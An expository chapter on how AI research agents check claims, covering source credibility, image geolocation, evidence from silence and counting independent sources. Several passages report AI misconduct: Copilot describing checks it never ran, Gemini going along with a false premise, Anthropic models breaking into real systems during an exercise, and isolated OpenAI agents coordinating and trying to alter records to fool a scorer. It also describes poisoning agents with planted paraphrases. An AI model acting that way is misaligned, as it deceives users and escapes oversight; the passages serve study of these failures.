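Models also have trouble deciding what to ask. Zhang (2026), in *Development and Evaluation of Assistive AI Systems for Assessing News Trustworthiness*, describes a 2025 competition in which experts researched news articles on the open web. They listed the questions a careful reader should ask and weighted them by importance. On average, the strongest system covered only about a third of the weighted questions. It had less trouble finding documents once it had a useful question.

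### Do models act on what they know about sources?

A model may know perfectly well that fan fiction is not evidence and still repeat it. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, generated documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of seven sources, from Encyclopaedia Britannica to anonymous rants. Because the subjects did not exist, a model could only get its facts from the documents. Each document came with a web address or other source label, and the instructions told the model to ignore untrustworthy sources. There were three tasks:

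- Alone: only an unreliable document answers the question, and the model should decline to answer.
- Conflict: a reliable and an unreliable document give different numbers, and the model should give the reliable one.
- Summary: the model writes a factual summary from a reliable and an unreliable document and should leave out what only the unreliable one says.

The table gives the error rates for three kinds of unreliable document: posts from the anonymous forum 4chan, fan fiction and unattributed texts.

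| Model | Alone | Conflict | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99–100% | 10–28% | 20–46% |
| o4-mini | 96–100% | 1–7% | 24–42% |
| o3 | 99–100% | 1–28% | 41–56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37–71% | 3–16% | 5–25% |

The models were good at choosing between two sources but very bad at rejecting a source when it was the only one they had. That is worrying because tracing a claim often ends at a single page. In one case, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source and that it should use the document only if something else backed it up. Nothing did, but its summary still named a grant programme that existed only in the story.

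Ahdritz and Kleiman also inserted conflicting invented details into 413 pairs of real news articles, each with one article from Reuters and one from an unreliable site. GPT-4o's error rate was 29%, compared with an average of 20% on the synthetic conflicts. Gemini's rose from 9% to 24%, partly because it often answered "I don't know". When asked why, Gemini could identify Reuters as the more trustworthy source, but it had not used this to choose an answer.

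All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The models also couldn't look anything up, so the test measures whether a model uses the reputations it already knows, which is a smaller skill than investigating an unfamiliar publisher.

### What assistants cite in practice

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, audited the sources that four chat assistants cited. They used 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They asked each assistant about each claim in six ways, three as someone checking the claim and three as someone who believed it. They took their ratings of the cited sites mainly from Media Bias/Fact Check.

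| Assistant | Rated sources that were credible | Rated sources that were not credible | Chats citing disinformation | Statements that a cited page supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% | 84.5% |

Sources not counted in the first two columns had mixed ratings. GPT-5 cited an average of 20 sources per chat and Perplexity cited 6, which helps explain how 15% of chats can contain disinformation when only 2% of sources are non-credible. Wording mattered a little, as GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources rose from 1.8% for the checker to 2.7% for the believer.

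The audit probably overstates how well the assistants would handle new claims, which have no fact-checks online yet. Fact-checks of the audited claims were already online, and both ChatGPT models cited at least one fact-checking site in about 89% of chats.

Expert reviewers were less satisfied with a public service in Iceland that answered questions about the EU before a referendum. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026), five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed the service's answers. They flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of the 187 web-search answers they reviewed. Most flags came from a single reviewer, so the figure mostly reflects that person's judgement. In 15 of the 77 written comments on web sources, reviewers complained that the answer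 cited a secondary report when a primary source was available.

Answers with flagged sources addressed the question and read well about as often as the others, so an editor who checks only the prose will miss many problems with the sources. The prompt told the model to prefer primary and authoritative sources and listed trusted sites. In a separate experiment, this list raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%.

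### Should reputation decide?

An agent that scores sources by reputation may reject correct claims from unknown sources and accept false ones from prestigious sources. Evidence supports both concerns.

Ratings cover only part of the web. Of the 40 sources in Schlichtkrull's human evaluation, Media Bias/Fact Check had reports on 29, and nine of those were incomplete or lacked crucial information. Vykopal and colleagues left unrated sites out of their source ratings, so citing these sites did not count against an assistant, but statements that relied on them could not count as credibly supported. On local issues, cited pages supported 83% of GPT-5's statements, but pages with a credible rating supported only 64%. For health, the figures were 86% and 82%. Some of the gap on local issues probably comes from local publishers that nobody has rated, though good local information may also be harder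 to find.

The SMeL Test goes further and treats every unattributed document as untrustworthy. That is reasonable for the conspiratorial rants in the test, but a model trained to do well on it might also learn to dismiss a leaked record or a witness's anonymous post. Agents already lean towards well-known sites. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the domains agents cite tend to rank higher than those in their search results overall. The paper treats this rank as a sign of authority, although the ranking it uses, Tranco, measures popularity.

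Reviewers in Iceland flagged several pages on Vísir, a mainstream news site that 61% of the public rates as politically independent. All the pages flagged as untrustworthy were opinion pieces contributed by members of the public. If the whole site had a single score, these pieces would benefit from the newsroom's reputation.

Ignoring reputation would be worse, though. In answers about the war in Ukraine, the four assistants cited around 130 disinformation sources, about three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. An agent can't trace every sentence it reads, so if it paid no attention to publishers, it would treat these sources as ordinary news.

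The objection is strongest when the agent relies on a score instead of evidence it could have read. Suppose a blog gets one figure in five wrong and a newspaper one in thirty. If they disagree and the agent has no other evidence, it should lean towards the newspaper. But if the blog links to the official table and the agent reads it, the blog's record hardly matters.

Reputation is most useful for deciding what to check first and how much support to ask for. An agent should record an unrated source as unrated and search further, not reject it for lacking a rating. It should also judge the particular item by who wrote it, which part of the site it appeared in, and how the writer could know what it claims. An agent that relies only on a fixed list of approved sites skips these steps, and Einarsson and colleagues warn that such a list gives editorial power to whoever maintains it.

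In the nurses example, the agent should cite the union's report because it gives the question and the counts, which the newspaper got wrong. The agent should also mention that the union has an interest in showing that its members are unhappy. A reputation score would probably favour the newspaper because of that interest.

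## Checking a claim against dates, places and records

A video often reaches an agent from an unknown account, with no citation to follow. The agent can still compare the post with what other people recorded about that place and day. It first has to split the claim into parts, because it needs different records to check different parts.

The open-source intelligence newsletter projectosint practises this on a post that reads "This video shows police using tear gas during a protest in Madrid" and gives the date as 10 June 2026. The claim has six parts:

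| Part | Records that could confirm or refute it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| It is a video of a real scene | Other people's footage of the same moment, plus authenticity checks on the file | Whether the caption fits |
| The people in uniform are police | Official pictures of uniforms, badges and vehicles | Where and when, since one force may work in many cities |
| They use tear gas | Police logs and statements, hospital reports, witnesses | Whether this cloud is that gas, since a smoke flare can look similar |
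| There is a protest | The organisers' notice to the authorities, local news reports | Whether the protest went ahead (for the notice) and whether this video shows it (for both) |
| The place is Madrid | Maps, street-level photos, satellite images | The date |
| The date is 10 June 2026 | Earliest upload, weather records, shadows | The exact day: an upload gives only the latest possible date, and many days have the same weather |

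Records may support every part of a claim but describe a different event from the one in the video. Police logs could show that officers fired tear gas at a protest in Madrid on 10 June, while the video came from another year. Something similar happened in October 2026, when an X user posted a video of a mass rally in Greece as if it were new. Greeks did protest against a visit by the US secretary of state on the day the video spread. But Malashenko (2026), writing for Lead Stories, found that Italian television had broadcast the footage on 28 February 2025, and that it showed a demonstration on the anniversary of a train crash. An agent that checked only whether there had been protests in Greece would have confirmed the claim.

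Splitting a claim also shows how confident the agent should be in the whole. If it is 90% sure of each of six independent parts, it should be only 53% sure of all six (0.9<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.53). The parts of a real claim usually depend on each other, so the true figure may be higher, but it can't exceed the figure for the part the agent is least sure of. One false part makes the whole claim false, though the agent should still report which parts are true.

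Footage cannot establish some parts of a claim. The Columbia Journalism Review describes an explosion in Gaza that several visual-investigation teams analysed. The videos could not show who was responsible, and some teams contradicted each other.

### Reverse image search

The easiest check is usually to look for other copies of the picture. A reverse image search engine converts the picture's colours, shapes and textures into numbers and looks for images in its index with similar numbers. The agent opens the matching pages and notes the earliest date, the caption and the photographer. For a video, it searches with several still frames. A copy from before 10 June 2026 would refute the Madrid date, but a later copy would not confirm it, because people repost old videos.

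The agent also has to compare the pictures, since the search engine may return a different picture of the same place. The Fix describes a Google search using an AI-generated daylight image of Piazza Santo Stefano in Bologna. Google identified the square, which a careless user could take as confirmation that the picture was real.

### Working out where and when

Geolocation means finding where someone took a picture. An investigator picks out distinctive features, such as a shop name, a church tower or a type of road marking, and uses them to propose a place. Then they compare the arrangement of several features with maps, street-level photos and satellite images, and look for anything that doesn't fit. A single matching feature is weak evidence because chain stores and standard street lamps appear in many cities.

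Chronolocation means working out when a picture was taken, mostly by setting limits. The picture can't be older than the newest thing in it, such as a finished building or a concert poster, and it can't be newer than its first upload. Shadows can narrow the time of day. If a 3-metre pole casts a 1.5-metre shadow on level ground, the tangent of the sun's height above the horizon is 3 / 1.5 = 2, so the sun is at about 63°. In Madrid on 10 June, the sun reaches that height once before midday and once after, and the shadow's direction shows which. But the sun takes nearly the same path around 2 July, and again every year, so shadows alone can't establish the date.

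A correct location doesn't make the footage genuine either. In December 2025, staff of the human rights group WITNESS described one such case in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*. Investigators had matched a viral video of an Israeli strike in Iran to a real street, and the strike itself is not in doubt. But experts using AI detection tools found signs that someone had altered the video, and whether anyone did is still unresolved.

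The WITNESS team also tested whether Gemini would notice an impossible date. They started with a photo of a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, that had burned down in July 2025, used AI to restore the building in the image, and added a timestamp of 15 October 2025. Gemini cited the shadows and street activity as support for the time on the stamp. It mentioned the fire only when the team asked whether the photo showed the building as it looks now. An agent can avoid this mistake by searching for the recent history of a place as soon as it has identified it.

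Models have become good at guessing where a photo was taken. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that the investigative group Bellingcat ran 500 tests in June 2025. ChatGPT o4-mini-high came first, but Google Lens beat most of the other models. In *GTPred*, Li, Chen and Wang (2026) had 15 models without web access guess the year and place of 370 photos. Gemini 3 Pro did best, scoring 0.88 out of 1 for the year and 0.85 for the place. The scoring gives partial credit, so a guess that is several years off can still do fairly well. The photos came from a website that explains the answers to a guessing game, so they probably contain more clues than most news pictures.

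Li and colleagues also found that date information improved the location results of five out of six models, while place information improved the dating results of only two. For example, signs referring to a member of the Beatles helped to date a photo of a rally to 1966, and that date pointed to Union Square in San Francisco, where people often gathered in those years.

The most common mistake in checking claims this way is to accept evidence about the same person or place at another time. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EviScene*, built an agent that combines picture inspection with web search, and warn that the pages it retrieves may concern a different activity, year or stage of an event. In one example, a picture appears to show the opening of a museum. The records are about the right museum but document only its construction, so they don't support what the picture appears to show.

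The agent can ask of each piece of evidence whether it would look the same if the claim were false. Suppose the claim is that a video shows this year's protest in Madrid, when it might show last year's. A banner naming a law that parliament passed in May 2026 would help to tell the two years apart, but a street sign would not, because it would look the same in both.

### Using news archives when no copy turns up

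Reverse image search found no pages for 172 (28%) of the 624 pictures from fact-checking articles studied in *NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system infers the date and place of such a picture from news articles about similar events, even if none of them contains the picture.

1. The researchers collected 415,193 articles from the New York Times and the Guardian, covering 2010 to 2023. A language model kept the 88,859 that seemed to describe a visible event, and wrote up to five captions for pictures that might illustrate each one.
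2. CLIP, a model that turns both pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers, ranks the articles by how closely their captions match the picture.
3. To find the place, a further model scores the picture against the places named in each article's keywords. The system multiplies this score by CLIP's and takes the place from the top article.
4. To find the date, the system groups articles that share a place and appeared within a 15-day span. It scores the picture against each group's place and dates, then takes the date of the best article in the best group.

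The main test used photos from TARA, a collection of 15,429 New York Times images. The researchers removed the articles that contained the test photos, so the system could not look up the answers in them.

| System | Exact date | Exact place | Combined score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier picture-to-article search from 2020 | 0.9% | 14.6% | 47.7 |
| Model writes a caption, then searches with it | 2.9% | 11.4% | 43.2 |
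| NewsRECON | 3.2% | 30.0% | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B, from the picture alone | 3.2% | 32.5% | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B with NewsRECON's top three articles | 4.8% | 35.5% | 59.4 |

Tonglet and colleagues also compared NewsRECON with CLIP+, an earlier system that chooses only among the dates and places in the test set. Under the same rule, NewsRECON got 31.5% of places exactly right and CLIP+ got 19.4%.

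The combined score makes the dating look more accurate than it is. Half of the score is for location, and it falls steadily from full marks at the right spot to zero at 1,000 kilometres away. The other half is for the date, and it gives credit for the right century or decade. The best system got fewer than one date in 20 exactly right. For the Madrid video, a system like this might well suggest Madrid, but it would be unlikely to identify the date as 10 June.

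It also often retrieves articles about the right place but the wrong event. In a manual check, at least one of the top three articles matched the location for 20 of 30 photos, but at least one matched the event for only 7 of another 30. Irrelevant articles can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. In a sample of 50 photos, the articles led Qwen2.5VL to correct five locations and abandon six correct ones, although they helped on the full test set. One photo, apparently of the Haiti earthquake, brought up articles about China because it showed an East Asian doctor.

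On the fact-checkers' pictures, an older system called COVE did best overall because it could use reverse image search. For the 172 pictures with no search results, Qwen2.5VL with NewsRECON's articles beat COVE by more than eight points on the combined score. An agent should therefore try reverse image search before it searches an archive, and treat what the archive suggests as a lead. The archive in this study came from only two newspapers, one American and one British.

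### How chatbots handle news pictures

In mid-2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested seven chatbots on ten photos by professional photojournalists. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports that only 14 of 280 answers correctly named the place, date and photographer, details a fact-checker could find fairly quickly through reverse image search. GPT-5 did best, but succeeded only slightly more than a quarter of the time.

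Most of the chatbots described the photo in words and searched for that description, which may fit many other photos, instead of comparing images. One mistook an earthquake-damaged kitchen in Morocco for one in Ukraine because both had a partly collapsed ceiling. Perplexity identified a photo of the 2024 floods in Valencia from a number plate, the style of the buildings and the muddy water, but this was the only one of the ten photos it got right. Grok picked out many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a T-shirt that read "Venice Beach" and placed the flood in Venice, Italy.

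Some answers also described checks that never took place. For a photo of the Myanmar earthquake, Copilot claimed to have read the file's metadata and searched on three engines, but the uploaded screenshot had no metadata. It concluded that someone named John Smith had taken the photo in Moscow. A developer can catch invented searches by checking whether the agent's trajectory contains a tool call for each search the answer describes.

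The Reuters Institute article describes a milder failure. When asked to find the source of an AI-generated video of OpenAI's chief executive shoplifting, Gemini found no match but gave irrelevant information instead of reporting this. The wording of a question also affected the answer. Gemini correctly identified a photo of a missile strike in Kyiv when the question was neutral, but when the user said they had read that it showed the Los Angeles fires, Gemini agreed and added invented details. An agent should therefore leave the claimed place and date out of its first question about a picture.

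Full Fact found the same problems in later models in a test published in August 2026. From February, just before publishing each fact-check, its reporters asked three Gemini models, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 a neutral question about the claim. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. All three Gemini models and ChatGPT mistook a video of a September 2025 "Unite the Kingdom" march for one of the May 2026 march. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the error after Full Fact had published its fact-check.

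These 39 errors don't give an error rate because Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked. Google objected that the models were out of date and said its website debunked the same claims when it retested them, but by then Full Fact's articles were available. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer service and that the questions contained links to posts instead of the images and videos themselves. The use of links matters because a model that can't open a video can only guess from the text around it.

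### When finding nothing counts

Silence counts against a claim only if the agent would probably have found a record had the claim been true. Suppose the agent gives a claim a probability *p* before searching, and a search would find a record with probability *s* if the claim is true and never if it is false. After an empty search, the probability becomes

*p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*)

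With *p* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.95, the probability falls to about 5%. With *s* = 0.1, it falls only to 47%.

If police used tear gas at a large protest in central Madrid, Spanish newspapers would almost certainly report it, and many people would film it. Finding no reports in Spanish a day later is therefore strong evidence against a claim that it happened. Finding none twenty minutes after the supposed event, or searching only English-language media, gives much weaker evidence. The lack of a satellite image is almost no evidence, because satellites rarely photograph a given street at the right moment. Even a thorough search may find no record of a private argument or a small village meeting that did take place.

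GPT-5 made this mistake in the Tow Center test. It called a real Reuters photo of destruction in Gaza AI-generated, on the grounds that such a striking scene would probably have appeared in the press and its supposedly thorough search had not found it there. This reasoning would have been sensible if the search had been reliable, but the search missed a photo that Reuters had published. A photo that no newspaper has printed may also still be real. All seven chatbots called at least one of the ten real photos AI-generated.

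An agent can estimate *s* by searching for a similar event that certainly happened, such as another Madrid protest of the same size. If it can't find that one either, the empty result isn't evidence against the claim. In its answer, the agent should say where, when and in which languages it looked, since a reader can't interpret "no reports found" without this.

When a model has no memory of a recent event, that is not evidence about whether the event happened. Hours after Maduro's capture, *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it and was told that it had not happened. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that the same question produced a correct answer two days after the capture because ChatGPT had searched the web. The model had probably not changed, so the first answer was likely wrong because ChatGPT chose not to search. Developers can prevent this by requiring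 a search before an agent denies that a recent event happened.

### Claims about the agent's own surroundings

An agent sometimes has to check a claim about where it is working. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had left them connected, and much of what they encountered suggested that the systems were real.

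In the incident that concerned Anthropic most, the model kept explaining these signs away by taking realistic details as evidence of an elaborate simulation. If an agent reasons like this, no observation can count against a claim.

Anthropic then showed the outputs from that run to separate copies of the same model, one at a time and without the surrounding history. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised signs that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the copies were asked directly, while the original model commented only when it chose to. But the original model described the output as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions, so this difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

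A developer could copy this method and have a fresh model judge each piece of evidence without seeing the agent's earlier conclusions, but better judgement may not be enough. When Anthropic edited the record to make the signs of a real system clearer, the model acknowledged more often that the system might be real, but continued about as often as before. It gave up its original plan only when the record explicitly stated that the system was live on the public internet. An agent therefore also needs a rule against taking any action that would cause harm if the system turned out to be real, for as long as that question is open.

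## Telling independent confirmation from repetition

The last of the four context checks is whether independent sources agree. A copy or paraphrase that adds no evidence is an echo. An agent that mistakes echoes for independent sources can become almost certain of a claim that rests on a single report.

Suppose five news sites report that a glassworks will close. Before reading them, an agent puts the odds of closure at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Each report triples the odds, because such a report is three times as likely to appear when the closure is real as when it is not.

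If the five reports are independent, the agent multiplies by three five times:

1/4 × 3<sup>5</sup> = 60.75, a probability of 60.75 / 61.75 ≈ 98%

If four of the sites copied the first, they would have published the same story whether or not it was right. Only the first report changes the odds, which become 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%.

Agreement alone doesn't show that sources depend on each other, since accurate sources agree because they describe the same facts. What matters is whether they would also be wrong together. Statisticians measure this with ρ, the correlation between the sources' errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the sources always make the same error. The effective number of independent reports among *n* reports is

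*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Nine reports with ρ = 0.8 count as 9 / 7.4, or about 1.2, independent reports. Adding more would hardly help, because at this correlation even an unlimited number would count as no more than 1 / 0.8 = 1.25.

The formula comes from survey sampling. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows that it is exact for numerical estimates whose errors follow a bell curve, with the same spread and the same correlation between every pair. It is only a rough guide for yes-or-no claims. It also fits badly when four of five sites copied each other and the fifth sent its own reporter, because the pairs are then not equally correlated.

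Investigators rarely know ρ. To estimate it, they would need many past claims that the same sources reported on and whose truth later came out, but the claim that the glassworks closed is only one case. The value also changes with the subject. Two newspapers may buy their foreign news from the same agency but send their own reporters to the local court. In *SCAFFOLD*, a proposal for deciding when old test results still justify reusing an agent's skills, Cho and Gupta (2026) warn that the formula does not directly apply when the correlation is unknown.

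### Why the reports themselves can't settle it

An agent might hope to recognise copies by reading the reports closely. Bara proves that this can't work in general. Take a yes-or-no question with even odds and two reports, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. Both answer yes. If the second is a copy, the probability of yes is 70%. If it is independent, the probability is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84.5%

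The agent sees the same two reports in both cases, so any single probability it gives will be wrong by at least seven percentage points in one of them. To do better, it needs information from outside the reports, such as who had access to what. The "Sybil" in Bara's title refers to an attack in which one participant poses as many.

Bara then measured the effect with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's quarterly revenue from three figures. The memos were off by a random amount. Software combined the model's estimates into a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time.

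| Reports | Memos behind them | Range contained the truth, treating reports as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 94% |
| 16 | 1 | 40% |
| 32 | 1 | 26% |
| 16 | 16 | 93% |

Adding more reports from the same memo narrowed the range but left it centred on the memo's error. The same calculation worked when each of the 16 reports had its own memo.

Reports that share a source can still be worth slightly more than one report, because a second reading may catch what the first missed. If σ² is the variance of the memo's error and ν² the variance of the reading errors, the average of *m* separate readings has an error variance of σ² + ν²/*m*. Rereading reduces only the second part. In the experiment it reduced even that part much less than the formula predicts, because the model tended to misread the same memo in the same way. Its reading errors had a correlation of about 0.72, which, together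 with Bara's variance estimates, implies a ρ of about 0.81. The 32 reports were therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones. They would have been worth about 2.8 if the reading errors had been uncorrelated.

These numbers come from one small model and one artificial task, and Bara could estimate the correlations only because he had set the true revenues himself. But a developer who has one model read a page several times should expect a similar problem.

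Bara also tested software that groups reports by how similar their explanations are. Changing only the style of the explanations changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while quadrupling the number of real sources changed it by 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. The test was deliberately harsh because it replaced the explanations with stock text with nothing specific to each report, which removed clues that real reports might keep. The test shows that such software can fail badly, but not how often it would fail on real news.

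### How agents treat copies

Deep research agents run many searches and often write a long report. In *Evidence Laundering* (2026), Ruihua Zhou and colleagues tested whether such agents count paraphrases of one false claim as separate support. According to the summary in *EchoSpec* by Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), the agents do. Zhou and colleagues also built a filter that reduced the effect by treating pages with the same underlying structure as one source.

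The filter depends on the copies keeping that structure. Yang and colleagues retested it on paraphrases with no common template, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model. They took the questions the agent answered correctly without planted documents and measured how often it adopted the false answer once the documents were added, a rate called conditional deference. A single false page misled the agent on 42% of these questions, and eight paraphrases raised this to 58.8%. The filter did not help, as the rate with it was 59.4%. A different filter, which clusters similar passages and removes suspicious ones, reduced the rate to 22.8%. Similarity is therefore useful against some kinds of copying, even though Bara's proof rules it out as a general solution.

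*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested language models as judges that accept or reject news. The table shows how often four of these models accepted a claim that came in three copies.

| What the judge saw | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Copies with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
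| Copies with a table of each one's outlet and origin | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |

Three of the judges trusted the copies more when they came from several outlets, although the extra outlets added no evidence. Gemini Pro accepted a single report 64% of the time and three copies from one outlet about as often, as a careful reader should. But it accepted every claim when the three reports used different wording.

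The note about a shared source made Gemini Pro reject every claim, including true ones about invented people. It apparently responded as if the note were a warning that the news was false. A claim from one source should count as one report, but Gemini Pro gave it less weight than that in this test. A developer who labels copies should therefore check that the agent still accepts well-supported claims from a single source.

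### What repetition does to a model's beliefs

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how models combine a new message with what they already believe. In more than ten million trials with twelve models, they recorded how probable a model found each answer, showed it a message from a tool or user proposing one of them, and recorded the probabilities again. Their results fit a simple rule:

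odds after = (odds before)<sup>*w*</sup> × strength of the message

A reader who follows the laws of probability has *w* = 1. On arithmetic problems, nine models had values between 0.20 and 0.65, so they gave their earlier beliefs too little weight. With *w* = 0.4, the agent treats its earlier odds of 1 to 4 on the glassworks as about 0.57 to 1. One report that should triple the odds then raises the agent's probability to 63%, when the correct figure is 43%.

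Kawada and Kellis found that repeated messages together move a model less than the sum of their separate effects, and that their order matters. The rule suggests that this happens because each new message makes the model discount everything it believed before, including what it learned from earlier messages, and not because the model is suspicious of repetition. If the rule applies to each of five reports in turn, with *w* = 0.4 and the same strength for every report, the agent ends at about 86%. It ends there whether the reports are copies, which should give 43%, or independent, which should give 98%. Real models also react to how a message describes its source, which may help or hurt.

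Correlated errors are also a problem because a model more easily accepts a wrong answer that it might have produced itself. Kawada and Kellis give the example of 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. If a calculator wrongly returns 137, the answer may seem plausible to a model because the last digit is right, while 138 fails a quick check of the last digit. A second copy of the same model is likely to make the errors that the first would accept, so it is a poor choice for confirming an answer.

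### When agents inform one another

Developers often run several agents on one question and take their agreement as a sign of reliability. The agents may share weights, training data, methods and assumptions, which *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) lists as reasons to doubt this. If one model writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is safe, one mistaken assumption could undermine all ten.

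Models from different developers are also less independent than they appear. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports a December study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, in which eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 machine-learning conference submissions. Together, the models agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. After the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ones. The study measures agreement with human reviewers, who also make mistakes, rather than the quality of the papers. Still, agents meant to check each other should record their conclusions before they see anyone else's.

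That precaution does not help when every agent reads the same misleading evidence. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) built such evidence from true fragments. For each of 1,090 Twitter rumours about six events, one agent collected true material that seemed to support the rumour, another arranged it into a series of posts, and a third checked the posts against the records. The posts never stated the rumour as an established fact. A separate model then read them, wrote its own interpretation and decided whether they supported the rumour.

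One rumour was that the police officer Ahmed Merabet was the first victim of the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. The posts placed him at the scene when the attack began and later reported his death. Neither fact shows who died first, but all five analysts accepted the rumour, and so did a judge model that read their reports and the posts. In another case, the posts about a siege in a Sydney café mentioned people at the windows and, separately, a count of 13 people. One analyst concluded that "Multiple sources indicate 13 hostages", although the posts had not established that everyone counted was a hostage.

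Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. Acceptance stayed above 50% when Hu and colleagues took a majority vote of five analysts or asked the judge. The analysts worked separately, but they had all read the same posts, so their votes all relied on the same source.

The acceptance rates probably include some reasonable inferences. In one case, the posts reported that a Germanwings flight had disappeared from radar and gave a timestamp of 9:39 UTC. A model that concluded the flight had disappeared at 9:39 went beyond what the posts stated, but by much less than in the Merabet case.

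Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that separates what each post directly supports from what a reader has to assume. It removes the assumptions and warns the agent if no single post still supports the claim. The warnings raised the accuracy of four models by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. Because the monitor checks each post separately, it may also warn against a conclusion that follows from two posts together.

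Agents can also start a rumour without anyone trying to deceive them. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares two incidents involving OpenAI agents with the way people spread information in disasters. In one, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation found a shared store of software packages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through it. They told one another that an automated scorer would inspect the transcripts of their work to judge whether it was legitimate, and some tried to alter their records. A scorer existed, but it made no such inspection, so no agent could have observed one, however many repeated the claim.

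Some of the agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, which let others check who had written them. A signature helps an agent notice when ten messages come from one sender. But it doesn't show how the sender knows what it claims, so ten correctly signed messages can still repeat one guess.

The agent that posted the first message later saw more messages appear and concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently overlooking its own influence. Other agents did invent the same message system without having seen it, but Simon points out that shared training or similar instructions could explain this. So agents built on the same model may not be independent even when they reach the same conclusion without communicating. Simon worked from published accounts, and the original investigators caution that their automated analysis may overstate how much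 the agents coordinated.

### Testing whether sources are independent

The agent can now look more closely at the five reports about the glassworks. Management announced the closure at a staff meeting on 2 June.

| Report | Date shown | What the agent finds |
|---|---|---|
| Local newspaper | 3 June, 9:10 | Interviews with two workers who were at the meeting. Says the works opened in 1952 |
| Regional news site | 3 June, 11:30 | Links to the local newspaper |
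| Business site | 3 June, 14:00 | No links. Also says 1952, but the works opened in 1925 |
| Trade magazine | 4 June | Quotes the redundancy notice that the company filed with the labour office |
| Blog | 1 June | Shares three sentences with the regional news site |

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) contains instructions for a model that grades this kind of check. The grader traces each source's support for the claim to its origin, which the instructions call the "evidence root", and groups the sources by root. Reposts, paraphrases and stories based on the same press release share a root. Separate interviews, measurements or datasets count as different roots, even when they concern the same event. An agent can use five signs to find the roots.

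1. Shared errors. Two writers are unlikely to get the opening year wrong in the same way by chance, so the business site probably copied the newspaper. But both could have taken the year from the same faulty web page and still have done their own reporting on the closure. Models of the same family may also make identical mistakes without copying, and a careful copyist corrects mistakes. Shared facts that are correct show nothing, since any accurate report would contain them.

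2. Shared wording. Three identical sentences suggest that the blog and the regional site have a common text behind them. Reporters who worked separately may also quote the same official statement, though, so the agent should ignore quotations and stock phrases. Different wording is weak evidence of independence, because a language model can paraphrase a story in seconds.

3. Citation links. The regional site links to the newspaper, which probably gave it the story. A link can also point to background reading in an article that has its own evidence, so the agent has to check which sentence it supports. A missing link proves little, as the business site shows. Cho and Gupta make the same point about records of where evidence came from: two items with no recorded connection may still share a source. Publishers who want to look independent can also hide where they got a story.

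4. Order of publication. A report can't be the source of one that came out before it. The blog seems to be the earliest, but its date falls before the meeting it describes, so the date must be wrong. Correct dates can mislead too. The trade magazine published after the newspaper without copying it, and two reports that appear hours apart may both come from a tip that nobody published.

5. Separate access to the facts. The newspaper spoke to people who were at the meeting, and the magazine read an official document. This is the best evidence of independence, because the other signs mostly reveal copying. It fails when a publisher invents an interview, when witnesses have compared their stories, or when everyone with access heard the same false statement.

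The agent puts the magazine in one group, and the newspaper and the three reports that probably repeat it in another. Counting each group as one independent report gives odds of 1/4 × 3² = 2.25, or a probability of about 69%, compared with 98% if all five reports are counted separately.

Even 69% may be too high, because both groups depend on the company's management. If management announced the closure to pressure the union and then dropped the plan, the workers and the notice would both have reported the announcement accurately, but the works would stay open. An agent therefore has to test independence for the exact claim it is checking, since the two groups are good independent evidence that the company announced a closure but much weaker independent evidence that the works will close.

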